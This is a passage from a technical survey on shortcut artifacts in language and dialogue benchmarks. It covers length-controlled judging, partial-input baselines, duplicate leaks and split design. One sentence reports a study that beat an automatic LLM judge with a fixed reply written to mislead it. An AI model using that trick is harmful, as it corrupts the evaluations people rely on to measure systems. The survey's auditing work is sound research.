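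After fitting the regression, they set D to zero to remove the length term and average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions. Suppose a system is exactly as good as the baseline, so q and h are both 0, but its replies are one standard deviation longer. If φ is 0.8, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, and the predicted win rate is 65%, compared with 50% when D is set to zero.

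With the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same concise and detailed prompts, compared with 22.9% to 64.3% before. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The narrower range is better evidence for the correction than the higher correlation, because Chatbot Arena voters also prefer longer replies.

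The correction applies only to length. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% by giving the same reply to every instruction. The reply ignored the instructions and was designed to mislead the judge.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

In Chatbot Arena, a person writes a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking by giving each model a strength, β, and choosing the strengths that best predict who won. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does Style Matter?*, added four features of style to this calculation: length, and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. The formula is:

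P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z is the difference between the two replies on one feature, and each γ is the estimated effect of that feature on the vote. For length, the researchers first divide the difference by the sum of the two lengths. A 300-word reply against a 100-word reply gives 200/400 = 0.5, while 3,000 words against 2,800 gives 0.03. They then rescale each feature so that its standard deviation is 1. The style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths, β.

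Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. The other three coefficients were between about 0.02 and 0.03. If two models are equally strong, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. That advantage is small in a single vote, but a ranking combines many thousands of votes, and neighboring models often have very close scores. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

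Neither regression can fully separate style from quality. A model's longest replies may also be its most informative, and voters may prefer them for their content. The regression would then attribute some of that preference to length, and the corrected ranking would penalize useful detail. The Arena researchers acknowledge that their estimates describe correlations in the votes. An experiment that changed only the length or formatting of a reply would give stronger evidence, though it is hard to lengthen a reply without adding or repeating content.

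A regression also controls only for the features it includes. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which wrote long, chatty replies full of emojis, ranked second in Chatbot Arena. The public version wrote more plainly and ranked 32nd when the site tested it. Neither emojis nor chattiness was among the four features from 2024, though the two versions may have differed in more than style, so the whole drop can't be attributed to these two traits. In May 2025, the site made style control the default for its ranking.

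## What a strong simple baseline does and does not prove

When a word counter matches a neural network, the benchmark may contain an artifact, but there are other possible explanations. The task may be easy. The neural network may be weak or undertrained, or the metric may hide its lead. The baseline may also rely on a cue that is just as valid outside the benchmark. An evaluator can check each of these:

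| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | Break the suspected pattern without making the items harder for people | The baseline's score falls, but people's scores don't |
| Easy task | Test both systems on new items from other sources | Both still score close to people |
| Weak neural model | Train a better model on the same data | The better model pulls far ahead of the baseline |
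| Metric | Score the same outputs in another way | A gap opens between the two systems |
| Valid cue | Look for the cue in ordinary conversations | The cue predicts the right answer there too |

The metric is the easiest to check because the evaluator only has to rescore existing outputs. On VisDial, for example, canonical correlation analysis came close to the neural models on mean rank but fell far behind on recall at 1. The answer format can also hide a difference. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares models on the same problems with and without answer options. Accuracy was 12 to 39 points lower when the models had to compute the answer. When given options, a model can eliminate implausible ones or work backward from each one.

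When a simple baseline ties with a neural model on a new benchmark, a common explanation is that the neural model is weak. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) lists six datasets whose first baselines soon looked poor. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the best score rose from 47% to 93%. A simple program that tied with the first system would have revealed little about later ones. But the later scores don't prove understanding either. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that larger models often succeed by finding subtler correlations.

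A simple baseline can score well because the task is easy or because the data contains an artifact, and the score alone doesn't show which. For keyword search on LongMemEval, one test would be to replace the unrelated filler with many sessions about the same car. If keyword search still found the right message, the task would be easy. If it failed where a person succeeded, its earlier score must have depended on the filler being unrelated.

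A simple baseline's strong score can have more than one correct explanation. On ShARC, the 2018 network was weak, the phrase "all of the following" is a valid cue, and the association of the label "irrelevant" with an empty history and scenario is an artifact. An evaluator who stops after confirming one explanation would miss the other two.

### What a model could do and what it does

An artifact shows that a system could score well without the intended ability, but not that a particular neural model does. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the model to a person who learns a task from flawed examples. The person has to rely on the flaws if we withhold the context, but may learn the task properly when given the full examples.

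They tested this on SNLI with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They selected test items that a hypothesis-only model or a word-count model had labeled correctly, then rewrote the premise so that the right label changed, and left the hypothesis alone. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, the girl walks the ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the right label is entailment. A model that uses only the hypothesis can't detect this change.

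RoBERTa, trained only on ordinary SNLI data, labeled about 73% of the 300 edited items correctly. A word-count model with access to both sentences got 16%, partly because the selection favored items whose original label it had predicted. RoBERTa must therefore have used the premise a good deal, but it did so unevenly. Its accuracy was 90% when the label changed from contradiction to entailment, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment.

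Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues automated this kind of test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023). They take the items that a model labels as entailment or contradiction and replace each premise with a random one from another item. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so the correct label is now neutral. The score is the share of predictions that change.

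The results varied widely by dataset. Models trained on MNLI (another name for MultiNLI) changed only 47% to 82% of their predictions, so they often ignored the premise. Models trained on RTE, a smaller inference dataset, changed 97% to 100%. On SQuAD 2.0, where a model answers questions about a passage, models changed at least 97%, even though question-only models do very well on that dataset. A strong partial-input baseline does not reliably show how the full model works.

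The two studies reach different conclusions from similar numbers. RoBERTa changed 73.4% of its MNLI predictions in Elazar and colleagues' test and got about 73% of Srikanth and Rudinger's edited SNLI items right. The tests aren't equivalent, but both suggest that RoBERTa usually, though not always, uses the premise.

Ordinary accuracy can't show whether a model uses the premise. Elazar and colleagues trained one version of T5, another language model, on MNLI alone and a second on MNLI plus examples with random premises. Both versions scored 89.3% on the standard test. In the random-premise test, the first changed 71.5% of its predictions and the second changed 99.7%. With GPT-3, adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy on MNLI but lowered the share of changed predictions from 92.9% to 62.0%.

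A good result on the random-premise test shows only that a model uses the premise. Elazar and colleagues point out that a word-overlap rule could score almost perfectly on this test, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis. Researchers need separate tests for other shortcuts, such as the reordered histories on ShARC.

Large language models may also have memorized test items during training. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed the nouns from inference items. Models that answered directly kept 36–72% of their performance on MNLI, but much less on Adversarial NLI. Memorization may explain part of this, since the models could have recognized the MNLI items even without the nouns, but it can't be the whole explanation because all eight models showed the same pattern on items they had not seen before. The paper concludes that robustness to such changes proves neither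 understanding nor memorization.

### Should any single word predict the label?

To call a pattern an artifact, we need a way to distinguish it from a legitimate cue. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. In a test of language understanding, they argue, no single word should carry any information about the label. Formally, for every label y and every word xᵢ:

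p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / |Y|

Here p(y | xᵢ) is the share of texts containing the word that have label y, and |Y| is the number of labels. In a test with two labels, positive and negative, exactly half of the movie reviews that contain "amazing" would have to be negative. Gardner and colleagues require this because context can reverse the effect of any word, for example through negation or sarcasm. A competent reader combines the words, so a system that gets the answer from one word hasn't used the ability being tested.

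They also show why human writers rarely produce such data. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, but a writer discards a negative review containing it with probability r and tries again. For every positive review with the word, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the share of positive reviews is:

p(positive | amazing) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the share is 67%. Collecting more reviews from the same writers doesn't bring it back to 50%.

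Larger datasets also make weaker patterns detectable. Gardner and colleagues measure the evidence for a pattern with a z-statistic:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p̂ is the observed share of a label among the n occurrences of a word, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is 1/3 on SNLI. If 40% of a word's occurrences are in contradictions, z is 1.4 for 100 occurrences and 14 for 10,000. The threshold for z is about 5 after correcting for testing 28,000 words. On SNLI, this test flags many words that don't look suspicious, such as "for" and "to" in neutral items and "there" and "near" in entailments.

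A trained model had learned some of these patterns. When Gardner and colleagues gave it single words on their own, the probability it assigned to the associated label was 8 to 15 points higher for strongly correlated words than for weakly correlated ones. They acknowledge that such inputs are unnatural, so the model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

Schwartz and Stanovsky object that the condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because word pairs can still reveal the label. In this small training set, every word occurs once with each label:

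| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

A model can memorize the four pairs without learning what "not" does, and then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Removing the correlations for pairs as well would leave these texts with no pattern to learn.

Many correlations reflect knowledge that a reader needs. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, but a text that mentions a gift often doesn't say so. A reader who didn't assume this would misunderstand many ordinary conversations. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that a model should have such default assumptions, even though they are sometimes wrong.

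*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) offers a more useful criterion, which is whether changing a word should change the label. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. Only the correlation with "pizza" is therefore an artifact. Word counts look the same in both cases, so someone who knows the task has to judge whether the label should change.

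The criterion also applies to conversations. On ShARC, changing the user's last reply from "yes" to "no" should often change the answer, so that reply is a valid cue, though an incomplete one. Adding a random scenario to an irrelevant question should not change the label, so the empty scenario is an artifact. In the depression interviews, Ellie's question about how long ago the participant was diagnosed predicts depression, but asking it would not change whether the participant is depressed.

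Gardner and colleagues' condition is too strict for most realistic benchmarks and better suited to a diagnostic test. They accept that relying on the word "amazing" is helpful if the goal is only to classify movie reviews. But a system can do well on ordinary reviews and still fail on "not amazing", and we would need a test with many such cases to find out.

### When the partial-input baseline fails

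A strong partial-input baseline reveals an artifact, but a weak one does not show that the data are free of artifacts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrate this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They made three copies of every SNLI item, one for each label, and replaced each premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model does no better than guessing on this dataset, because every hypothesis occurs equally often with all three labels. A model that also sees the premise can get every item right by copying it.

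A premise-only baseline would expose this trick, so they designed another that neither baseline can detect. They added one code word to the premise and one to the hypothesis, and the combination determines the label:

| Code word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
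| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so one code word alone doesn't help predict the label. The code words also satisfy Gardner and colleagues' condition, so a search for suspicious single words would miss them. But a model given both sentences only needs to learn nine combinations of code words.

Feng and colleagues then looked for similar patterns in the real SNLI data. Their hypothesis-only BERT model scored 70.1%. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving about 15% of the items the first model had missed. In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the premise's last noun is "camera". The hypothesis-only model wrongly predicted entailment, while the model with the extra noun correctly predicted contradiction. In SNLI's photo captions, children who face a camera are often smiling.

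This is still an artifact by Eisenstein's criterion, although it is partly knowledge about the world, since people do smile for photographs. The boy in the premise is "smiling at the camera", but the label would still be contradiction if he were smiling at a dog.

A partial-input baseline also can't detect word overlap, because overlap depends on two texts. A benchmark designer who tested only partial inputs could therefore miss the overlap cue that identifies many of ShARC's irrelevant questions.

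### Answering from the options alone

Recent language models make partial-input results harder to interpret because they can sometimes infer the missing input. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models by giving them the answer options without the question, using 1,000 items each from ARC (school science), MMLU (mostly college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning.

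All 12 models scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing gives about 25%. The table shows options-only accuracy for six of the other models.

| Model | ARC, direct (%) | ARC, with reasoning (%) | MMLU, direct (%) | MMLU, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
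| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |

Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw only the answer options, and in at least 25 when they also saw the question. Longer reasoning helped only slightly. These models are all more than a year old, and current ones may well do better.

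The researchers read 180 reasoning traces on ARC from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen model to find out how the models chose their answers. In some traces, the model relied on shallow cues, for example picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, it recalled facts about the options, eliminated false options, looked for shared features, or guessed the missing question.

In one trace, the options were oil, coal, trees and aluminum. Gemini identified trees as the only renewable resource, guessed that the question was which resource is renewable, and chose trees. Among ARC traces that included a guess at the question, the guess matched the original question in 83% of those with a right answer and 9% of those with a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. ARC traces that used a shallow cue had about half the odds of reaching the right answer.

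A trace may not describe how the model reached its answer. In one of several checks the researchers ran, GPT-5 predicted the chosen option from the trace more than 90% of the time. The researchers treat the traces as soft evidence. The 83% figure needs similar caution, because a model that picks trees for a poor reason can easily generate a question that fits.

Changing the options gives more direct evidence. One question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. Without seeing the question, Gemini correctly chose the car engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, Gemini wrongly chose the glass bottle. This suggests it had relied on finding the odd one out.

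Balepur and colleagues argue that inferring the question is less of a problem than using a shallow cue. That is reasonable for a science test, where the model still needs to know which resources are renewable, but less so for a test of dialogue comprehension. If a model guesses from the question and options that the mother in DREAM wants to correct her son's bad habit, it has shown common sense, but not that it can follow the dialogue. Similarly, if a model can guess the answer on a memory test without the user's history, it has not shown that it can remember that history.

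### How BenchMarker counts shortcuts

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) automatically checks whether models that answer an item without seeing its question have inferred the question or used a shallow cue. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answer the item from its options alone and then guess the question. Another model judges whether each guess means the same as the original question. The item counts as having a shortcut only if the models choose the right answer but guess the question wrong.

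This changes the results a lot. On TruthfulQA, the models could solve 83% of the items from the options, but BenchMarker found shortcuts in only 6%. On HellaSwag, it found them in 31%. The best judge agreed with human labels on 82% of the items in a validation set, about as often as two people agreed with each other (84%).

The TruthfulQA figure is probably too low, because the benchmark's answer options often give away the question. For example, anyone who reads that watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system can guess what the question was. A model that guesses the question correctly may therefore still have chosen its answer by style, as Namjoo and colleagues' classifier did. BenchMarker also asks the model to choose an answer before it guesses the question, so the model can work backward from the option it has chosen.

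Removing the flagged items from all 12 benchmarks in the study didn't change the ranking of ten models, and GPT-5's average accuracy only went from 87.8% to 87.7%. Models weren't more accurate overall on items with shortcuts than on the rest, which suggests that the shortcuts BenchMarker can detect do little to inflate ordinary scores. Shortcuts that BenchMarker misses could still have an effect.

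## How to test a benchmark for shortcuts

BenchMarker checks for shortcuts only in the options of multiple-choice items, so it covers a small part of the problems a conversational benchmark can have. A fuller audit starts by checking for duplicated data, because duplicates distort every later score. The evaluator then runs simple baselines to find shortcuts a system could exploit, and tests the neural model on altered or specially chosen items to see which shortcuts it uses.

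### Duplicates in the training and test data

A model can answer a test item from memory if the same item is in its training data. Wen, Luo and Mou (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, found that this is common in DailyDialog and in OpenSubtitles, a collection of film dialogue. They measured the overlap of two utterances u and v as:

R(u, v) = 2 × shared words / (words in u + words in v)

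Each item is a context and a reply. The overlap between two items is the lower of their context overlap and their reply overlap, so that two conversations don't look like duplicates just because both open with "hello". A test item's score is its highest overlap with any training item. In DailyDialog, 23.15% of the test items were identical to a training item, and in OpenSubtitles, 34.49% were.

T5-small, a small pretrained model, scored about 34 BLEU-2 on DailyDialog. When Wen and colleagues removed the test items whose overlap with the training data was above 0.80, the same model scored about 8. On OpenSubtitles the score fell from 15 to 3. In one case the model answered "Nice to see you, Patrick" with "Bob! I hear your team won the match." The name Bob could only have come from the training data.

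The duplicates came from the datasets' sources. DailyDialog's conversations come from language-learning websites, which probably share teaching material. In OpenSubtitles, a film and its remake have different identifiers, so a check that compares only identifiers would miss their shared dialogue. To address a similar problem, *CMT-RAG* (2026) groups dialogues by source document instead of dialogue ID.

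The result also depends on whether whole dialogues or single exchanges are compared. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting*, compared whole dialogues and found exact copies of 134 of DailyDialog's 1,000 test dialogues in the training set. This 13% is well below the 23% for single exchanges, probably because one changed line stops a whole dialogue from matching, while its unchanged exchanges still match.

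Duplicates don't always raise scores much. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) studied ten datasets of human and machine-written text, including one in which 35% of the texts were exact copies. Keeping all near-copies of a document on the same side of the split lowered average macro-F1 by only about 0.005. Memorizing a label adds little to a classifier's score if it would have predicted the label correctly anyway, but a memorized reply gets a perfect BLEU score.

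A large language model may also have memorized benchmark items from its pretraining data, which is often secret. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* searched the public training data of the OLMo models for 13-word sequences from two inference benchmarks. It found the premises of 72% of the items in the first round of Adversarial NLI and 21% of those in MNLI, but only 1–4% of the long hypotheses. Items whose premises were found were no more robust to missing words than the rest. Writing new items rules out memorization more reliably. The same paper created 368 items based on Wikipedia text from after September 1, 2026, and 14 volunteers checked them.

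A duplicate check can't find a pattern that different items share. Removing every duplicate from ShARC, for example, would still leave the association between the label "irrelevant" and an empty history and scenario.

### A ladder of baselines

The next step is to run baselines in order of complexity, on the same items and with the same metric as the neural model.

| Baseline | What a high score reveals | What it can't detect |
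|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | Uneven classes | Any cue in the text |
| Length and formatting only | Differences in how people or programs produced each class | Vocabulary |
| Word overlap | Matches between two parts of the input | Cues within one part |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | Give-away words | Word order, or the same word in two texts |
| Feature-engineered forest | Combinations of features, such as the type of rule and the last reply | Features that nobody thought of |
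| Partial input | Cues in the part that remains | Cues that need the missing part |

A very simple baseline can score well on a poorly chosen metric. Wen, Zhang and Tan studied systems that predict whether the next turn of a conversation will express a different emotion. If the emotion changes in a share r of cases, a program that always predicts a change has a precision of r and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2r/(1 + r). On EmoryNLP, one of their four main datasets, r is 0.722 and the program gets an F1 of 0.839, although its AUC would be 0.5, the level of chance.

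The baseline should also have the same information as the neural model. Wen, Zhang and Tan used a table of how often each emotion follows another, which needs the current emotion as input. On MELD, a set of television dialogues, all six neural models beat the table when a basic classifier had to guess the current emotion. When both sides received the correct current emotion, the table beat all six by 0.032 to 0.064 in AUC. On DailyDialog, with duplicates removed, the neural models won under both conditions. Testing only the first condition would have made the neural models look better on both datasets.

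### Separating formatting from vocabulary

Voznyuk and Grabovoy published a thorough version of the length-and-formatting step in October 2026. Their ten datasets contain scientific abstracts, introductions and peer reviews, and the task is to tell human from machine-written text. They trained a logistic regression on 27 features, none of which identifies a word:

- four measures of size, such as the number of words and the average sentence length
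- four measures of word shape and variety, such as the average word length
- the rates of ten punctuation marks
- four formatting features: line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes
- five other rates, such as those of digits and capital letters

This content-free probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.833 to 0.997. It works like the six-feature classifier that Namjoo and colleagues ran on TruthfulQA, but it uses more features, including formatting.

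The researchers ran three more tests to find the source of the score. First, they trained a classifier on the four formatting features alone. Second, they normalized the text by collapsing line breaks and repeated spaces and replacing curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, then ran the full probe again. Third, they trained a TF-IDF classifier on words and word pairs, which normalization doesn't affect.

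| Dataset | Probe, macro-F1 | Probe after normalizing | Formatting only, AUC | TF-IDF, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024 abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.880 |
| COLING-2025 abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 | 0.916 |
| M4 peer reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 | 0.998 |
| GPABench2 computer science abstracts | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 | 0.999 |
| CHEAT abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 | 0.992 |

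On the SemEval abstracts, formatting alone separates human from machine-written text almost perfectly. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with a typical line of 76 characters, while the machine-written ones came from an API as a single block. Every human abstract contains a double space, but only 2.0% of the machine-written ones do, so a program that looks for a double space is about 99% accurate. The difference is an artifact of how the files were processed and doesn't reflect who wrote them.

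GPABench2 has the opposite pattern. Formatting is almost useless there and normalizing changes nothing, but TF-IDF reaches 0.999. Voznyuk and Grabovoy attribute this to a real difference in style between people and machines. That is plausible, but ChatGPT wrote all the machine texts, so a classifier might learn ChatGPT's style and fail on text from other models.

Some neural models have no access to the formatting. DeBERTa's tokenizer, the program that splits text into units for the model, discards line breaks, while RoBERTa's keeps them. RoBERTa scored 0.995 to 0.997 on the three sets of abstracts with the formatting cue, and DeBERTa scored 0.687 to 0.773. But after training on those abstracts, RoBERTa gave every text the same label on the four datasets without the cue.

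The same tests apply to dialogue data if the evaluator also normalizes speaker labels and timestamps. Some of DailyDialog's near-duplicates differ only in such labels, which suggests that its conversations didn't all go through the same processing. If one class of conversations came from a messaging app and the other from an API, a classifier could learn to tell them apart by their export format.

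### The Test-set Stress-Test

A baseline trained on the training set can miss patterns that exist only in the test set, and many new benchmarks have no training set. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set*, revised in 2026, propose using the test set for both. Their Test-set Stress-Test is a partial-input baseline with cross-validation, and they developed it for questions about images and videos:

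1. Remove the image or video from every item, leaving the question and any answer options.
2. Divide the items into five parts, called folds.
3. Train a model on four folds, with the right answers, and score it on the fifth.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the fifth one once.

Every item then has a score from a model that never trained on it. For a multiple-choice item, this bias score s(x) is the probability the model gives to the right option. For a numerical question, it measures how close the model's answer is to the correct one. The benchmark's score is the average over all items.

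The main version uses the language model Qwen2-7B. Brown and colleagues also score the model before training it on the other folds, to separate the effect of that training from what the model could already do. Suppose it gives the right option of a four-option question a probability of 0.30 before training and 0.85 afterward. The question's bias score is 0.85, and 0.55 of that comes from patterns in the test set.

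| Benchmark | Material | Before training | After training on the other folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | videos of indoor scenes | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | images | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| VideoMME | videos | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMStar | images, chosen to require vision | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU | images, with expert-level questions | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The large gains are on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose questions follow templates. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases.

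On MMMU, by contrast, GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice items correctly without the image, but Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from the other folds. That depends a little on the metric, since the share of items on which Qwen2-7B ranked the right option first rose by 5.4 points. GPT-4o's success therefore probably comes mostly from knowledge it gained in pretraining, rather than from patterns in the benchmark. Testing only whether a model can answer without the image could not have separated these two explanations.

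The second version replaces the language model with a random forest trained on hand-picked features. It trains in seconds, and the developer can see which features matter. On VSI-Bench's questions about object size, nearly all the forest's predictive power comes from the average size of each kind of object. Dishwashers average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a program that always answers 90 cm for dishwashers will usually be close.

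The forest calculates this average from the right answers in the other folds, which a model being tested normally doesn't have. Its 43.0% on VSI-Bench therefore measures how well the other answers predict an item's answer, not how a model without the video would score. The same is true of the language model's 42.7, since it also trained on those answers. But a developer can get similar information legitimately from training data made with the same templates. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 such questions, its score without the video rose from 25.9 to 44.7.

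Features based on answers can also leak the answer to the item itself. If three dishwashers in the training folds measure 88, 90 and 92 cm, their average of 90 cm is a fair feature for a fourth one, but an average that includes the fourth's own measurement is not. To check for this leak, Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the answers in the held-out fold, which should leave all of that fold's features unchanged.

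A high bias score is a reason to inspect an item, but it doesn't prove the item is flawed, and different models can flag different items. On VSI-Bench, only 68 of the language model's 200 most suspicious items were also among the random forest's 1,000 most suspicious, compared with about 39 expected by chance. An item with a low score may still contain a pattern that a stronger model would find.

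An evaluator can apply Brown and colleagues' method to dialogue by withholding the conversation, though they did not test dialogue. The model would train on only the questions and options in DREAM, or only the candidate replies in a response-selection test. If training on the other folds greatly improved its score on the held-out fold, that would mean the test set has patterns in the text the model still sees.

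### Why a dialogue must stay in one fold

Questions about the same video share a scene, so with random folds a model can score higher by learning facts about that scene. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene in one fold, the random forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0 to 38.8. The language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting results from both kinds of folds.

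The problem can be worse in dialogue, where consecutive items often share most of their text. *The Neighbour's Label* (Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that predict the next dialogue act, such as a request or a confirmation, from the five preceding utterances. In SGD, a set of conversations with virtual assistants, the inputs for consecutive assistant turns share three of their five utterances. If items are assigned to folds at random, the training data may contain a near-copy of the test input, labelled with the assistant's previous act.

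Copying that label gives the right answer if the act stays the same and the wrong one if it changes. The effect on the total score is:

change = (share that stay the same × effect on those) + (share that change × effect on those)

Suppose the act stays the same in 20% of items. If copying raises accuracy by 10 points on those items and lowers it by 3 on the rest, overall accuracy changes by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4 points, so the leak makes the system look slightly worse.

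Amini and colleagues tested a TF-IDF classifier on three datasets. Random folds lowered its average score on two and raised it on the third. In all three, the classifier did better when the act stayed the same and worse when it changed. A drop in the average score therefore doesn't show that a split is clean, and they recommend reporting scores separately for cases where the act stays the same and cases where it changes.

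The same leak can reach a language model through its prompt. Many systems search a pool of labeled examples and add the most similar ones to the prompt. With TF-IDF search, the previous part of the test dialogue was among the four retrieved examples for 97.6% of SGD items. On AMI, a set of recorded meetings, the leak made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrongly repeat the previous act more often, on 34% of items instead of 10%. Removing the test dialogue from the pool prevents the leak and did not detectably lower accuracy on SGD.

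Amini and colleagues created all these leaks on purpose and did not rerun any published system. But of the 78 dialogue studies they reviewed, 4 split their data by window rather than by dialogue, and how the data was split was unclear in 22.

Splitting a dataset by whole dialogues can still put the same speaker in both the training and test data. Each of the 11 Turkish conversations in *Real-TurnTurk* (2026) includes one of two recurring speakers, so its five folds can't keep speakers separate, and its scores may overstate performance on new speakers. For ShARC, the evaluator should keep all examples from the same source document in the same split, as Saeidi and colleagues did.

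### Tests of the model itself

None of these steps shows that a particular model uses a cue. McCoy and colleagues addressed this with HANS, the test set that contains the examples about the judge and the actor. It covers three faulty rules about when a premise entails a hypothesis:

- It entails anything made up of its own words.
- It entails any unbroken stretch of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would then entail "The actor danced."
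- It entails any complete phrase or clause within it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would then entail "The artist slept."

HANS has 10,000 items for each rule, and the rule gives the right answer on half of them. MNLI's training data has 2,158 items that fit the word-overlap rule and only 261 that break it, so a model that follows the rule gets most of these items right. Four models trained on MNLI scored almost perfectly on the HANS items that fit the rules. On the items that break them, they mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would score 50%.

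Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, turned this gap into a number:

HEUR = accuracy on items that fit the heuristic − accuracy on items that break it

The table gives their results for the word-overlap part of HANS. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The average column shows the mean of the two HANS accuracies.

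| Model | MNLI accuracy (%) | Items that fit (%) | Items that break (%) | HEUR | HANS average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 1 epoch | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 | 50 |
| BERT-base, 6 epochs | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 | 53 |
| BERT-large, 6 epochs | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 | 75 |
| RoBERTa-base, 6 epochs | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 | 87 |

Bandel and colleagues conclude that larger models and longer training reduce reliance on word overlap, although ordinary test accuracy barely changes. The HEUR score can be misleading on its own. With longer training, BERT-base's score fell by 75 points, but its average accuracy on HANS was still close to chance. The model had largely stopped relying on word overlap but had learned little to replace it. RoBERTa-base has a slightly higher HEUR score than BERT-base but is far more accurate. An evaluator should report both accuracies along with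 the difference between them.

A similar score would be easy to compute for DREAM. A question would fit the shortcut if the right answer resembles the dialogue more than the other options do, and break it if a wrong option resembles the dialogue most.

Word overlap still affects newer models. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models represent a sentence as closer to its paraphrase than to a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. Recent embedding models did almost perfectly when the similarly worded sentence changed a name, but struggled when it changed only a color, a size or who did what to whom. An evaluator who uses such a model to search for duplicates could therefore mistake items with different meanings for copies.

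Another approach is to edit the inputs. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) tested a classifier on movie reviews that contain a numerical rating. Removing the rating changed 9% of its predictions, and reversing it, for example from 9 to 1, changed 34%. The result from removing the rating is better evidence of a shortcut, since a person might also hesitate over a glowing review with a rating of 1.

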